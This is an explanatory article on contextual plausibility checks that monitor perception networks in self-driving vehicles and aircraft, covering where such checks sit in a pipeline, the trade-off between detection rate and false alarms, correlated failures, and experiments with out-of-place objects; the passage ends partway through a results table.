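# Contextual plausibility checks as a runtime safeguard in machine perception

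## What a contextual plausibility check is and where it sits in a perception system

A contextual plausibility check is a test that a machine runs on the output of its own perception software during operation. It checks whether a reported object is consistent with the rest of the scene, the way the object moves, or the readings of other sensors. Engineers add such checks to self-driving cars, drones and robots because the neural networks that interpret sensor data sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence. Most of the research concerns road vehicles.

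As a car approaches a junction, its camera might pick up a stop line, a pedestrian crossing, a street nameplate and a sign on a pole, which its software labels as a speed limit. These objects are individually ordinary but odd together, because the sign beside a stop line and a crossing is usually a stop sign. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses this scene to explain its check, following earlier experiments in which stickers on a stop sign made a network read it as a speed limit. A driver who noticed the mismatch would slow down and look again. A plausibility check detects the mismatch automatically, but it does not determine which sign is on the pole. Someone may have tampered with a stop sign, or the town may really have put a speed limit there.

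*Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception* (Keser, 2023) defines plausibility as the degree to which a network's outputs agree with "established domain knowledge or expected behavior". That knowledge can come from outside the image. *Context-Aware Intelligent Vehicles* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes in context the map, nearby road users, weather and light, traffic rules, the state of the vehicle and its occupants, and messages from roadside equipment. For example, if the map records a stop at a junction, the check can flag a speed-limit reading there as doubtful without analysing the image.

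Plausibility checks are a type of runtime safety monitor, which checks a machine-learning component while it runs and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) studies these monitors for aircraft that land using cameras. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) explain why perception needs them. Networks learn from examples, so there is no written specification to verify them against, and nobody can test every image they might encounter. The network's own confidence score doesn't help much either, since it can be high when the answer is wrong.

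### From sensor to brakes

The documentation for Autoware, an open-source platform for self-driving vehicles, is detailed enough to show where a check can go. In its *Perception component reference implementation design*, the pipeline takes input from lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points), cameras and radar. One module removes the lidar points that come from the ground. An object detector then lists the objects in each frame, with the class, position and shape of each. A tracker links these detections over time into one track per object and estimates each object's speed. A prediction module extends the tracks into the future, the planner chooses a path and a speed, and the control software turns these into steering and braking.

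The obvious place for a check is directly after the detector. Autoware has several there to "eliminate obvious false positives" (*detected_object_validation*). One removes a reported object if fewer than ten lidar points fall inside it. Another removes objects that lie outside the lanes on the map, though by default only those of unknown class.

Checks on motion must run after the tracker, because a single frame doesn't show motion. Later in the pipeline, Autoware's *Planning component design* places a validation step between the planner and control to test the planned trajectory. This step is independent of the planning modules, so a fault in one of them cannot disable the test. Autoware takes its stop lines from the map, so it would stop at a mapped junction even if a camera misread the sign. The hazard in the opening scene therefore applies to cars that depend on reading signs.

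Emergency braking comes last. According to Autoware's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)*, this module can work directly from lidar points, so it can stop the car for something the other modules failed to detect in time. According to the same document, settings that make the module brake earlier may also make it brake unnecessarily more often.

### Three errors, one of them mostly out of reach

An object detector can fail in three ways. It can miss a real object, report an object that is not there (a ghost object), or report a real object as the wrong class (a misclassification), such as a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Attackers can try to cause any of these failures, using what Li and colleagues call hiding, appearing and miscategorisation attacks.

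A plausibility check that examines reported objects cannot find the ones the detector missed. Keser points out that only the network's output would activate the checker he planned to run alongside it, so the checker could find false positives but not missed objects. Better rules or more training data will not remove this limit, because it comes from the checker's place in the pipeline. This is a serious limit, since a pedestrian who never enters the object list is one of the worst failures in perception.

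A monitor can catch an object that the main detector missed only if the object left some other trace in the sensor data. Ferreira and colleagues describe a two-camera monitor that treats an object found in only one image as a probable miss. *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (2023) uses a separate detector for body parts. If it finds an arm and a head where the main detector reported no person, this suggests that the main detector overlooked someone. A track that ends in the middle of an open road also suggests a miss. Some detectors propose many candidate regions and then dismiss most of them as background, and Li and colleagues run their check on the dismissed regions too.

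### Which relations a check can test

Psychologists had worked out most of the list before self-driving cars existed. In *Scene Perception*, Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) proposed that five relations may be enough to distinguish a coherent scene from a display of unrelated objects, and they illustrated each relation with a fire hydrant that violated it. They used still drawings and their observers relied on sight alone, but a machine can also check motion and agreement between sensors.

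| Relation | Biederman's violation | A road example |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence ("Probability") | A hydrant in a kitchen | A speed limit sign beside a stop line and a crossing |
| Position | A hydrant on top of a mailbox | A moving lorry outside every lane on the map |
| Size | A hydrant larger than a building | A pedestrian four metres tall |
| Support | A hydrant floating in air | A car with nothing under its wheels |
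| Occlusion ("Interposition") | A building visible through the hydrant | Lidar points from a wall that the reported car should hide |
| Motion | – | A cyclist who jumps ten metres between two frames |
| Agreement between sensors | – | A car in the camera image with no lidar points where it should be |

Biederman and colleagues called support and occlusion physical relations because an observer can spot a violation without knowing what the object is. They acknowledged that support is not purely physical, since birds and balloons can normally float. Co-occurrence, position and size are semantic relations because they depend on the object's identity. An observer must know that an object is a hydrant, for example, to judge whether its size is normal. Similarly, a machine's size check on a reported pedestrian relies on the label being tested, while a check for lidar points works on any solid object.

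Ferreira and colleagues cite a simple motion check that flags flickering, because a real object should not keep appearing and disappearing from frame to frame. Sensor checks can be more elaborate. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) takes the position, dimensions and heading that a network predicts for a vehicle, calculates the radar signature such a vehicle should produce, and measures how far the observed radar points lie from it. But Ferreira and colleagues note that other sensors help mainly with geometry. At the junction, lidar can confirm that a plate stands on a pole but reveals little about what is printed on it, so the check has to rely on co-occurrence or the map for that.

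### Context inside the detector and context beside it

Detectors can also use context, so they are easy to confuse with a separate plausibility check. Some re-score their candidate objects according to how well they go together. Liu and colleagues list newer systems that use road geometry and neighbouring objects to estimate distance, or the weather to determine how to combine the sensors. A detector that re-scores objects might find a stop line, raise its score for "stop sign", and report a stop sign. That would be a better guess, but the planner would receive no warning of the conflict. A separate check leaves the label unchanged and attaches a warning that it does not fit.

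The human visual system seems to work in the first way, and it misses out-of-place objects more often as a result. Biederman and colleagues showed 96 students drawings of scenes for 150 milliseconds each and asked them to judge whether a named object had been at a marked spot. The students missed the object 24.9% of the time when it was in a normal setting and 45.0% of the time when it broke one or more of the five relations. Breaking a relation made the odd object harder to see but did not affect normal objects elsewhere in the same drawing. This is a problem when the odd object is a hazard, such as a sofa on a motorway.

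A separate check avoids that problem because it leaves the detector's original report intact. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a safety team can also develop it later without retraining the detector. How independent the check is depends on where its knowledge comes from. Li and colleagues observe that ordinary detectors already absorb context, because their deeper layers draw on larger parts of the image. A check trained on the same photographs may well repeat the detector's mistakes, while one that uses a map or radar has a better chance of catching them.

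### What happens after the alarm

An alarm has no effect until another part of the system acts on it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machines that act in the physical world, states that "Detection alone cannot prevent harm" and treats monitoring, blocking commands and recovery as separate jobs. When a plausibility check flags a doubtful detection, a suppressing response deletes the detection or gives it less weight. A cautious response keeps the detection and makes the vehicle slow down, stop or ask for help.

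If the doubtful object is a ghost, suppressing it avoids the needless stop that caution would cause. If the object is real but unusual, caution delays the car somewhat, while suppression makes the system miss an object it had correctly detected.

Autoware's validators suppress detections, and one of them has deleted real objects. A user of an earlier version filed a bug report, *obstacle pointcloud based validator node Incorrectly removes the small DetectedObjects (traffic cone)*, because the detector found traffic cones only occasionally and the validator deleted the ones it found. The documentation also describes a rule, off by default, that removes objects whose direction of travel differs from the lane's by more than 45 degrees. If applied to cars, this rule would remove detections of cars driving the wrong way.

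The vehicle may still respond to an object that has been deleted from the object list. The planner receives the lidar points of obstacles separately, as data that Autoware's *Perception component design* calls "more primitive" than detected objects, and emergency braking can also use lidar points. However, with its documented default settings, emergency braking discards any cluster of fewer than ten points, which is also the validator's minimum, so both can reject the same small object.

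Cautious responses can also be dangerous. Ferreira and colleagues name two usual fallbacks, a handover to a human driver and emergency braking, but warn that a handover is hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction and that braking may be unsafe on a highway. They also suggest the milder option of replacing a disputed label with a broader one, so that an object somewhere between "car" and "truck" becomes a "vehicle". The junction sign could likewise be labelled a sign of unknown meaning, and the car could approach it ready to stop.

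To judge whether suppressing detections helps, *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* subtracts the number of real people its monitor would wrongly discard from the number of false detections it catches, and treats a negative result as harm to the system. This is a sensible minimum test, though it gives discarding a real person the same weight as removing a false detection.

### Detection rate, false alarm rate and AUC

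Most checks produce a suspicion score for each report, and the designer picks a threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. The detection rate is the share of real errors that the check flags. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 reports, of which 20 are wrong (the numbers are invented):

| | Total | Flagged, high threshold | Flagged, low threshold |
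|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports | 20 | 12 | 18 |
| Correct reports | 980 | 10 | 98 |

The high threshold gives a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of about 1%. The low threshold raises these to 90% and 10%. Both columns use the same check. For comparison, Biederman and colleagues told 48 people which object to look at and where. From a 150-millisecond glance, the participants detected 88% of violations with 10.3% false alarms, though the experimenters had picked obvious violations.

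To compare checks without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong report gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

AUC is convenient, but a vehicle runs at one threshold, probably one with very few false alarms. Li and colleagues tested their check on altered stop signs at several settings, and it caught 93% of them at a false alarm rate of 10% and 54% at 0.1%. Low false alarm rates matter most on the road because the tests are so frequent. Autoware's tracker publishes its objects ten times a second. With 20 objects in view, checking every object at every update makes 200 tests a second, so a false alarm rate of 1% produces two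 false alarms a second on average. A designer can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but this also delays the reaction to correct alarms.

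## When a check lowers total harm and when it moves the harm elsewhere

A plausibility check lowers total harm if the errors it prevents would have caused more harm than its false alarms do. This depends on the check's detection rate and false alarm rate, but also on how often the detector makes dangerous errors, what the vehicle does after an alarm, and how harmful a collision is compared with a needless stop.

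### The break-even condition

Suppose a vehicle follows N tracks, and its perception software makes a dangerous error on a share p of them. The check flags a share d of those errors, and the vehicle's response repairs a share r of the flagged ones. If an unrepaired error causes L units of harm on average, the check prevents N·p·d·r·L units of harm.

The remaining tracks, a share of 1 − p, are correct. The check wrongly flags a share f of them, and each false alarm costs C, so the false alarms cost N·(1 − p)·f·C. N appears on both sides and cancels out. The check therefore lowers total harm when

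p·d·r·L > (1 − p)·f·C

*That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, reports d = 99% and f = 5% for a check called PercepGuard. This worked example uses those rates and assumes 100 dangerous errors in 1,000,000 tracks, with a response that repairs every error the check catches (r = 1).

| | Tracks | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors | 100 | 99 |
| Correct outputs | 999,900 | 49,995 |

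The check raises about 505 false alarms for each error it catches, so it lowers total harm only if a dangerous error (such as a crash) does more than about 505 times as much harm as a false alarm.

That ratio doubles to about 1,010 if the vehicle can repair only half of the flagged errors, perhaps because some alarms come too late. A better detector also raises the ratio. With 10 dangerous errors per million tracks instead of 100, the ratio for the same check is about 5,050. A check worth adding to a poor detector may therefore do net harm on a good one, unless its false alarm rate also falls.

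The rates p and f must also refer to the same unit. A false alarm rate of 5% per frame produces far more false alarms than 5% per track, because one track lasts many frames.

### Rare errors and the false alarm rate

The same arithmetic applies to intrusion detection in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from intruders. Even if an alarm system catches every intrusion, its false alarm rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. The detection rate matters much less. If the false alarm rate stays at 1 in 100,000, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces the share of real alarms only from about 66% to 58%.

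The problem is called a fallacy because people's intuition about it is poor. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people outnumber true positives among the few sick ones.

A car can act on less reliable alarms than a security officer can. Axelsson expected officers to start ignoring alarms once many of them were false, but software can respond every time, even if an alarm has only a 1-in-506 chance of being correct. If a collision does 10,000 times as much harm as a needless stop, the check in the worked example prevents about 20 times as much harm as it causes.

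That calculation unrealistically treats every false alarm as equally harmful. A car that brakes for one correctly identified object in 20 would be almost impossible to use. Drivers behind it might hit it, and its owner would probably turn the check off. If the check alerts a human driver instead of braking, frequent false alarms also lower r, because the driver learns to ignore them, as the security officer does.

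Designers therefore have good reason to accept a lower detection rate in return for fewer false alarms. The next table applies other published rates to the same assumed 100 dangerous errors per million tracks. *VOGUES* is another check on whether objects behave consistently over time. Li, Zhu and colleagues ran the stop-sign check at several thresholds. Both sets of rates come from deliberate attacks, so they may not hold for ordinary errors.

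| Check | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Break-even ratio L/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 99% | 5% | 99 | 49,995 | 505 |
| *VOGUES* | 96.78% | 3.29% | 97 | 32,897 | 340 |
| Stop-sign check, low threshold | 93% | 10% | 93 | 99,990 | 1,075 |
| Stop-sign check, high threshold | 54% | 0.1% | 54 | 1,000 | 19 |

The high threshold is much easier to justify, but it misses nearly half of the errors and isn't necessarily the better choice. Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 39 more errors and adds 98,990 false alarms, or about 2,540 for each extra error caught. If a dangerous error does more harm than 2,540 false alarms, the low threshold results in less total harm. If it does more harm than 19 false alarms but less than 2,540, the high threshold results in less.

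Some checks cannot be made stricter to reduce false alarms without losing all detection. *DeepGuard* (2021), a monitor that warns of abnormal driving conditions, used a threshold with a false alarm rate of 5%. At stricter settings it gave no warnings, so both its false alarm rate and its detection rate fell to zero.

### The pedestrian on the motorway

Imagine that a car's detector reports a pedestrian on a motorway. Pedestrians are so rare there that, before considering the image, the odds of one being present are 1 to 100,000. The image evidence is strong, however: the detector is 1,000 times more likely to make such a report when a pedestrian is present than when there is none. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence:

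1/100,000 × 1,000 = 1/100

These invented numbers give a probability of about 1% that the pedestrian is real. The report is almost certainly wrong, but the car should still brake. If a collision is 10,000 times as harmful as a needless stop, driving on has an expected harm of about 99 needless stops, while braking causes at most the harm of one. At that ratio, the car should brake whenever the odds that the pedestrian is real are better than 1 to 10,000.

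A check that suppresses any report with a probability below 50% would discard the report of this pedestrian. Even if its estimate of 1% were accurate, the result would be a disaster, because the check ignores how much harm each mistake causes. People do walk in unlikely places. The woman who died in the Tempe crash of 2018 was crossing the road away from any pedestrian crossing.

Suppression in effect swaps the two harms in the break-even condition, because a correct alarm usually saves one needless stop, while a false alarm can lead to a collision. Suppose 1 report in 100 is a ghost, each ghost would cause one needless stop, and the check again has a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of a million reports, it deletes 9,900 ghosts and 49,500 real objects. If a collision again counts as 10,000 times as harmful as a needless stop, the check breaks even only if fewer than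 1 in 50,000 of the deleted real objects leads to a collision. That limit is very demanding, even though most deleted objects might be harmless, such as parked cars, and other parts of the vehicle might still react to some of the rest.

A milder cautious response can lower total harm where hard braking would raise it. Suppose slowing gently does one-hundredth as much harm as a hard stop but prevents only half of the collisions. In the first worked example, the check would then break even if a dangerous error did about 10 times as much harm as a hard stop, compared with 505 times if the car braked hard at every alarm. The car can therefore slow gently for doubtful alarms and brake hard only for those that are probably correct.

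The harm from a false alarm also depends on when it happens. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe a plausibility check on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went into a series of stalls on 12 May 1997. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and so as a sign that the data bus carrying the reading had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the alarm triggered an automatic reset of the bus, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank for a while as they tried to recover.

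The average harm per false alarm would have been misleading in that case. Correct data look implausible mainly in abnormal situations, so a plausibility check may raise many of its false alarms in emergencies, when losing correct information does the most damage. For example, a car's check might reject a correct detection of a pedestrian on a motorway.

### Counting the same context twice

The motorway calculation applied the rarity of pedestrians once. That is harder to guarantee with a trained detector, because its training photographs may already have taught it that pedestrians seldom appear on motorways. In that case the odds of 1 to 100 are the detector's output, and they include the prior. If a check then multiplies them by the prior again, it gets

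1/100 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000

At these odds, the expected harm from driving on is only one-thousandth of the harm from a needless stop, so the car wrongly drives on. Both components used the same true fact about motorways, so the system counted it twice. If the system had counted it once, the decision would have favoured braking by about 100 to 1.

There is evidence that vision models absorb priors of this kind. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) took 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a photograph. They kept the photographs and correct answers but replaced each object with one for which the scene suggested the wrong answer. For a photograph of a baseball field, they replaced a baseball bat with a vehicle, which was also present. For a rural scene, they replaced a truck with a sheep. Neither was there, though a cow was.

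The team tested four vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Their F1 scores, which fall when a model misses objects or reports absent ones, were between 96 and 100 on the original questions and between 58 and 61 on the changed questions. Li, Ling and colleagues attribute the drop to a conflict between weak evidence from the object's own part of the image and a strong expectation from the rest of the scene. Both tests used the same photographs but different objects, so some of the new objects may have been harder to see. The models also weren't detectors built for driving. Still, the drop is large enough that a designer should assume a detector's score already reflects some context until tests show otherwise.

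A check can avoid double counting by using a source that the detector never had, such as a map or a radar. It can also estimate the prior in the detector's training data and divide it out before applying a new one, but this works only if the detector's scores are close to real probabilities. If neither is possible, a cautious check is safer. It can still raise too many alarms, but it never dismisses a pedestrian because the prior is low.

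### How much the rest of the scene reveals

Context is also weaker evidence than the stop-sign example might suggest. *Image-Level Attentional Context Modeling Using Nested-Graph Neural Networks* (2018) measured its strength in Visual Genome, a collection of about 108,000 everyday photographs with labeled objects. The study used a version with 150 object classes.

Entropy here measures how uncertain someone would be about an object's class before looking at it. If all 150 classes were equally common, the entropy would be 5.01, the natural logarithm of 150. Because some classes are much more common than others, it is actually 4.61, equivalent to a choice between about 100 equally likely classes. When the researchers revealed one other object, chosen at random from the same photograph, the entropy fell to 4.08, equivalent to about 59 classes.

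The difference of 0.53 means that one neighbouring object makes the true class about 1.7 times more probable on average (geometric mean). This is useful but small compared with the factor of 1,000 from the image evidence in the motorway example. A whole scene should give more information than one random object does, but the dataset was too small for the researchers to measure that directly.

A detector on its own labeled 66.1% of the objects correctly, and a network that combined information from the whole image labeled 67.6% correctly. The gain may have been small because the detector already used some context.

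These figures are averages, and some combinations of objects are far more informative than the average. A stop line is strong evidence for a stop sign, but a tree can appear next to almost anything. A co-occurrence check is likely to work well in a few kinds of scene and poorly in many others. A threshold low enough to catch errors in the uninformative scenes will probably also cause many false alarms there.

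### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Even with stronger context, a more basic problem would remain, because unusual reports can be right and ordinary ones wrong. A check for unusual objects would flag a report of a sofa on a motorway even if the sofa was really there. It would accept an 80 sign misread as a 60 sign if both limits were plausible for the road.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) use this point to criticise how researchers evaluate runtime monitors. Many studies test how well a monitor detects out-of-distribution inputs, meaning those that differ from the training data. Guérin and colleagues argue that a safety monitor should instead detect inputs outside the model's scope, which they define as the set of inputs on which the model is correct. Scope depends on the model, so two networks trained on the same photographs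 need different monitors if they make different mistakes.

To test whether novelty is a good substitute for error, they simulated a perfect novelty detector. They already knew which images came from outside the original dataset, so the simulated monitor could reject all of those and accept the rest. They tested it with two image-classification networks and 27 test sets, which contained new kinds of object, images altered by blur or brightness, and deliberate attacks.

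Even for new kinds of object, the perfect novelty detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. In the tests with altered images and attacks, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct answers. When the team compared six real monitors, the best at detecting novelty were not always the best at detecting errors. These tests used small images with one label each, so the percentages do not apply to road scenes, but a novelty detector can also miss errors on familiar road scenes and reject correct answers on unfamiliar ones.

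Unusual inputs still deserve caution, and an example in the same work supports this. As the researchers brightened a set of test images in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. A monitor that detected only the brightest images could not identify which answers were wrong, but most of the answers it flagged would be. Slowing down makes sense for a car in that position, but deleting the outputs is harder to defend. After the first step, a monitor that rejected every brightened image would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

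Two recent works on camera-based aircraft landing use the idea of model scope. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* loosens the definition to cover inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate, which suits a task whose output is a position rather than a label. The monitor in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) rejects a prediction if the network's internal features that normally support it are absent, even when the image looks ordinary and the output is confident. This could catch errors that a context check would accept, but engineers must first establish which features the network relies on.

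Guérin and colleagues also found an easy way to slightly improve monitors that learn what is normal from the training data. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Monitors usually learn from all of the images, so they treat these failures as examples of safe behaviour. Leaving the misclassified images out raised the average share of errors that one simple monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

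### When the detector and the check fail together

In the break-even condition, d is the share of the detector's errors that the check catches. It can be much lower than the check's overall success rate. Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and a second sensor used as a check misses 1 in 10. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000. But if the check misses half of the pedestrians that the detector misses, this happens once in 2,000, and d is 50% instead of 90%.

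The detector and the check can miss the same pedestrian more often than their overall miss rates suggest, even if they share no fault. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 500 stands in strong glare. The detector misses half of those pedestrians and nobody else, so it misses 1 in 1,000 overall. The check also misses half of the pedestrians in glare, and enough of the others to miss 1 in 10 overall. Multiplying the overall rates gives 1 joint miss in 10,000. But even if glare affects the two independently, they both miss 1 pedestrian in 2,000 (1/500 × 1/2 × 1/2). A miss by the detector suggests difficult conditions, in which the check is also more likely to fail.

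The theory behind this comes from software engineering, where safety-critical systems sometimes run two programs that separate teams have written for the same task. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. The model gives every input a difficulty, which is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. The probability that two independently written programs both fail is then

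(average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance is never negative, so the true probability is at least that high, and the two are equal only if every input is equally difficult. In an example with five possible inputs, one program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, a pair would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but the actual rate is 0.37%, about 110 times higher. The second program still helps, but only a little, because it also fails in about 64% of the cases where the first one fails.

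Experimental results are consistent with the model. Littlewood and colleagues describe a study by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of a program, and each version ran on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. On average, groups of three that voted on the answer were still about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups did worse than some single versions. Redundancy usually helped, but nobody could have calculated the benefit from the versions' separate failure rates.

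Using different methods can reduce the overlap. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams deliberately develop with different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, and the variance in the formula becomes the covariance of the two patterns. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than independence would predict. A camera that performs poorly in the dark and a lidar that performs poorly in spray might come close to this on some roads. However, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. A check trained on the same photographs as the detector is at the other extreme, since the same scenes are probably hard for both.

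Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is safe. Their second channel is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may contain no faults, so they call it "possibly perfect". The system can fail on an input only if the first channel fails on that input and the second channel is imperfect. Whether the second channel is imperfect does not vary from one input to the next, so the first channel's failure on a difficult input is no evidence that the second is imperfect. The probability that the system fails on an input is therefore at most the first channel's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the second channel is imperfect.

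The idea grew out of work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has a software protection system of about 100,000 lines and a much simpler hard-wired backup. In an example with cautious numbers, Littlewood and Rushby assume that the first channel fails once in 1,000 demands and that the second has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. They multiply these to get 1 in 100,000, then add another 1 in 100,000 for causes that could defeat both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement, for a total of about 2 failures in 100,000 demands. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

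Perception checks will rarely qualify. Nobody could credibly claim that a neural network that judges whether a scene looks normal is perfect. A simple rule is more promising, because engineers can prove that its code meets its specification. But the monitor on Flight 903 also met its specification, and it failed the pilots because a high roll rate was a poor sign of a broken data bus. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that how well a tested property reveals the event it is supposed to reveal varies from case to case, so engineers have to measure it as a reliability. For a perception check, that means measuring d on the detector's own errors.

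They also give a formula for the risk of a system with a monitor, and it has the same two sides as the break-even condition:

risk ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F_A × P_B1) + c₂ × (M₂ + F_B2 × P_B2)

The first half covers failures that the monitor misses. c₁ is the cost of such a failure, F_A is how often the main system fails, and P_B1 is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could let a failure through. The second half covers false alarms. c₂ is the cost of a false alarm, P_B2 is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could cause one, and F_B2 is the rate of false alarms in a monitor with that flaw. M₁ and M₂ are the rates of missed failures and false alarms that come from shared parts, such as a sensor. If a detector and its check use the same camera, dirt on the lens counts toward these two rates, and improving the check's code will not reduce them.

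An attempt to prevent false alarms can make a warning depend on the system it is meant to back up. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel between tanks. The one in control gave the correct commands, but a fault stopped them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could warn that they were low, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed.

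Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms, because the fuel computers normally had better information. The condition meant that the independent warning worked only if the main system's failure had already been detected. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead. That test could have raised an alarm much earlier in the flight, and they expect it would rarely raise a false one.

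## Tests on photographs with out-of-place objects

An elephant in a living room is a hard case for a plausibility check because a correct detection looks implausible. The detector must recognise the elephant despite the furniture around it, and the check must flag the elephant as out of place without treating the detection as false. Researchers have tested both abilities on photographs, but they have studied recognition far more than flagging.

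### Finding the odd object

Choi, Torralba and Willsky (2012), in *Context Models and Out-of-context Objects*, proposed flagging out-of-place objects as a separate task. Until then, researchers had judged models of context mainly by how much they improved recognition. Choi and colleagues collected 209 photographs of out-of-place objects, such as a car in a swimming pool, and tested their model on the 161 in which such an object belonged to one of the model's 107 classes.

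The model was trained on ordinary annotated photographs and has two main parts. The first is a tree that links classes that tend to appear together. It includes hidden variables, many of which turned out to correspond to scenes such as kitchens and streets. The second part infers what each object rests on and compares this with what such objects usually rest on. An object's final score is the higher of its two violation probabilities, so the model also indicates whether the mismatch is with the other objects in the scene or with what the object rests on.

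When the researchers supplied the correct label and outline of every object, the model ranked an out-of-place object first in 118 of the 161 photographs (73%). It did not flag a car squeezed between two buses, because cars and buses often appear together.

The results were much worse when the labels came from a real detector. Most of the context models did no better than ranking detections by the detector's confidence and treating the most confident one as the odd object. That crude method worked because some photographers had made the odd object the focus of the picture. The support part of the new model did clearly better than the other models, and adding co-occurrence made its results slightly worse.

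Every photograph in this test contained an out-of-place object, so the model only had to choose which object it was. A plausibility check running in a car must also decide whether anything is out of place, and in almost every frame nothing is.

### Moving an elephant around a room

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it at different positions in a photograph of a living room, and ran a leading detector on each version. The detector missed the elephant in many positions and once labelled it a chair. Adding the elephant also made the detector miss a cup and a book it had previously found, and relabel a chair as a couch. People seem to fail differently. In the experiment by Biederman and colleagues, an out-of-place object was hard to see but did not affect recognition of the normal objects around it.

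To measure the effect on other objects, the researchers moved pasted objects across 29 photographs in steps of five pixels. By a fairly lenient standard, the detections of the original objects changed at 20.6% of positions. The figure fell to 4.5% when they counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the original detections. Most of the disruption therefore came from pasted objects covering others, but some occurred without any overlap.

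Another experiment showed that changing only an object's surroundings can change its label. A detector had labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. The label stayed the same when the researchers blanked out everything outside the cat's box, but changed to "cat" when they also blanked out the background inside the box. When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog".

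The pasting itself, as well as the unusual combination of objects, could cause these errors. Pasting leaves abrupt edges that would be rare in a detector's training images, and Rosenfeld and colleagues saw similar errors when they copied an object to another place in the same photograph.

### Comparing labels with and without context

Acharya, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues*, predict each object's class twice, with and without context, and measure how much the two predictions disagree. They expect context to help a model identify an object that belongs in a scene and to mislead it about one that does not.

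The prediction with context comes from a graph contextual reasoning network. A standard detector first draws a box around each object, and another network converts the contents of each box into numerical features. Each box becomes a node in a graph. The network then processes the graph in two ways:

1. The representation graph passes features between neighbouring nodes and predicts each object's class from the result.
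2. The context graph passes along the neighbours' classes, positions and box sizes, and predicts each object's class from those.

Training uses only photographs of objects in normal settings and alternates between the two graphs until their predictions converge. A separate classifier that receives only the contents of one box makes the prediction without context.

Each prediction is a set of probabilities, one for each class. The check compares the two sets using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose the box-only classifier gives 95% to "elephant" and 5% to "sofa", while the network with context gives 10% and 90% (the numbers are invented). The divergence is then

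0.95 × ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.90) ≈ 2.0

For a real sofa, the predictions might be 95% and 97% for "sofa", with the remainder on "elephant". The divergence would be only about 0.006. A threshold between the sofa's divergence and the elephant's would flag the elephant but not the sofa.

This design can flag an object without marking it as false, because the box-only label is still available. That label matters because, in the tests, adding the context graph raised the share of ordinary objects labelled correctly from 77% to 98% but lowered the share for out-of-place objects from 69% to 30%.

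To test the check, the researchers made 106,036 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 classes of object. In about two-thirds of the images, they put an outdoor object indoors or an indoor object outdoors. In the rest, they enlarged an object to between two and five times its usual size. They also used computer-generated indoor scenes from another team.

| Test images | Information given to the check | AUC |
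|---|---|---|
| Altered photographs | True boxes and labels | 0.980 |
| Altered photographs | True boxes, predicted labels | 0.897 |
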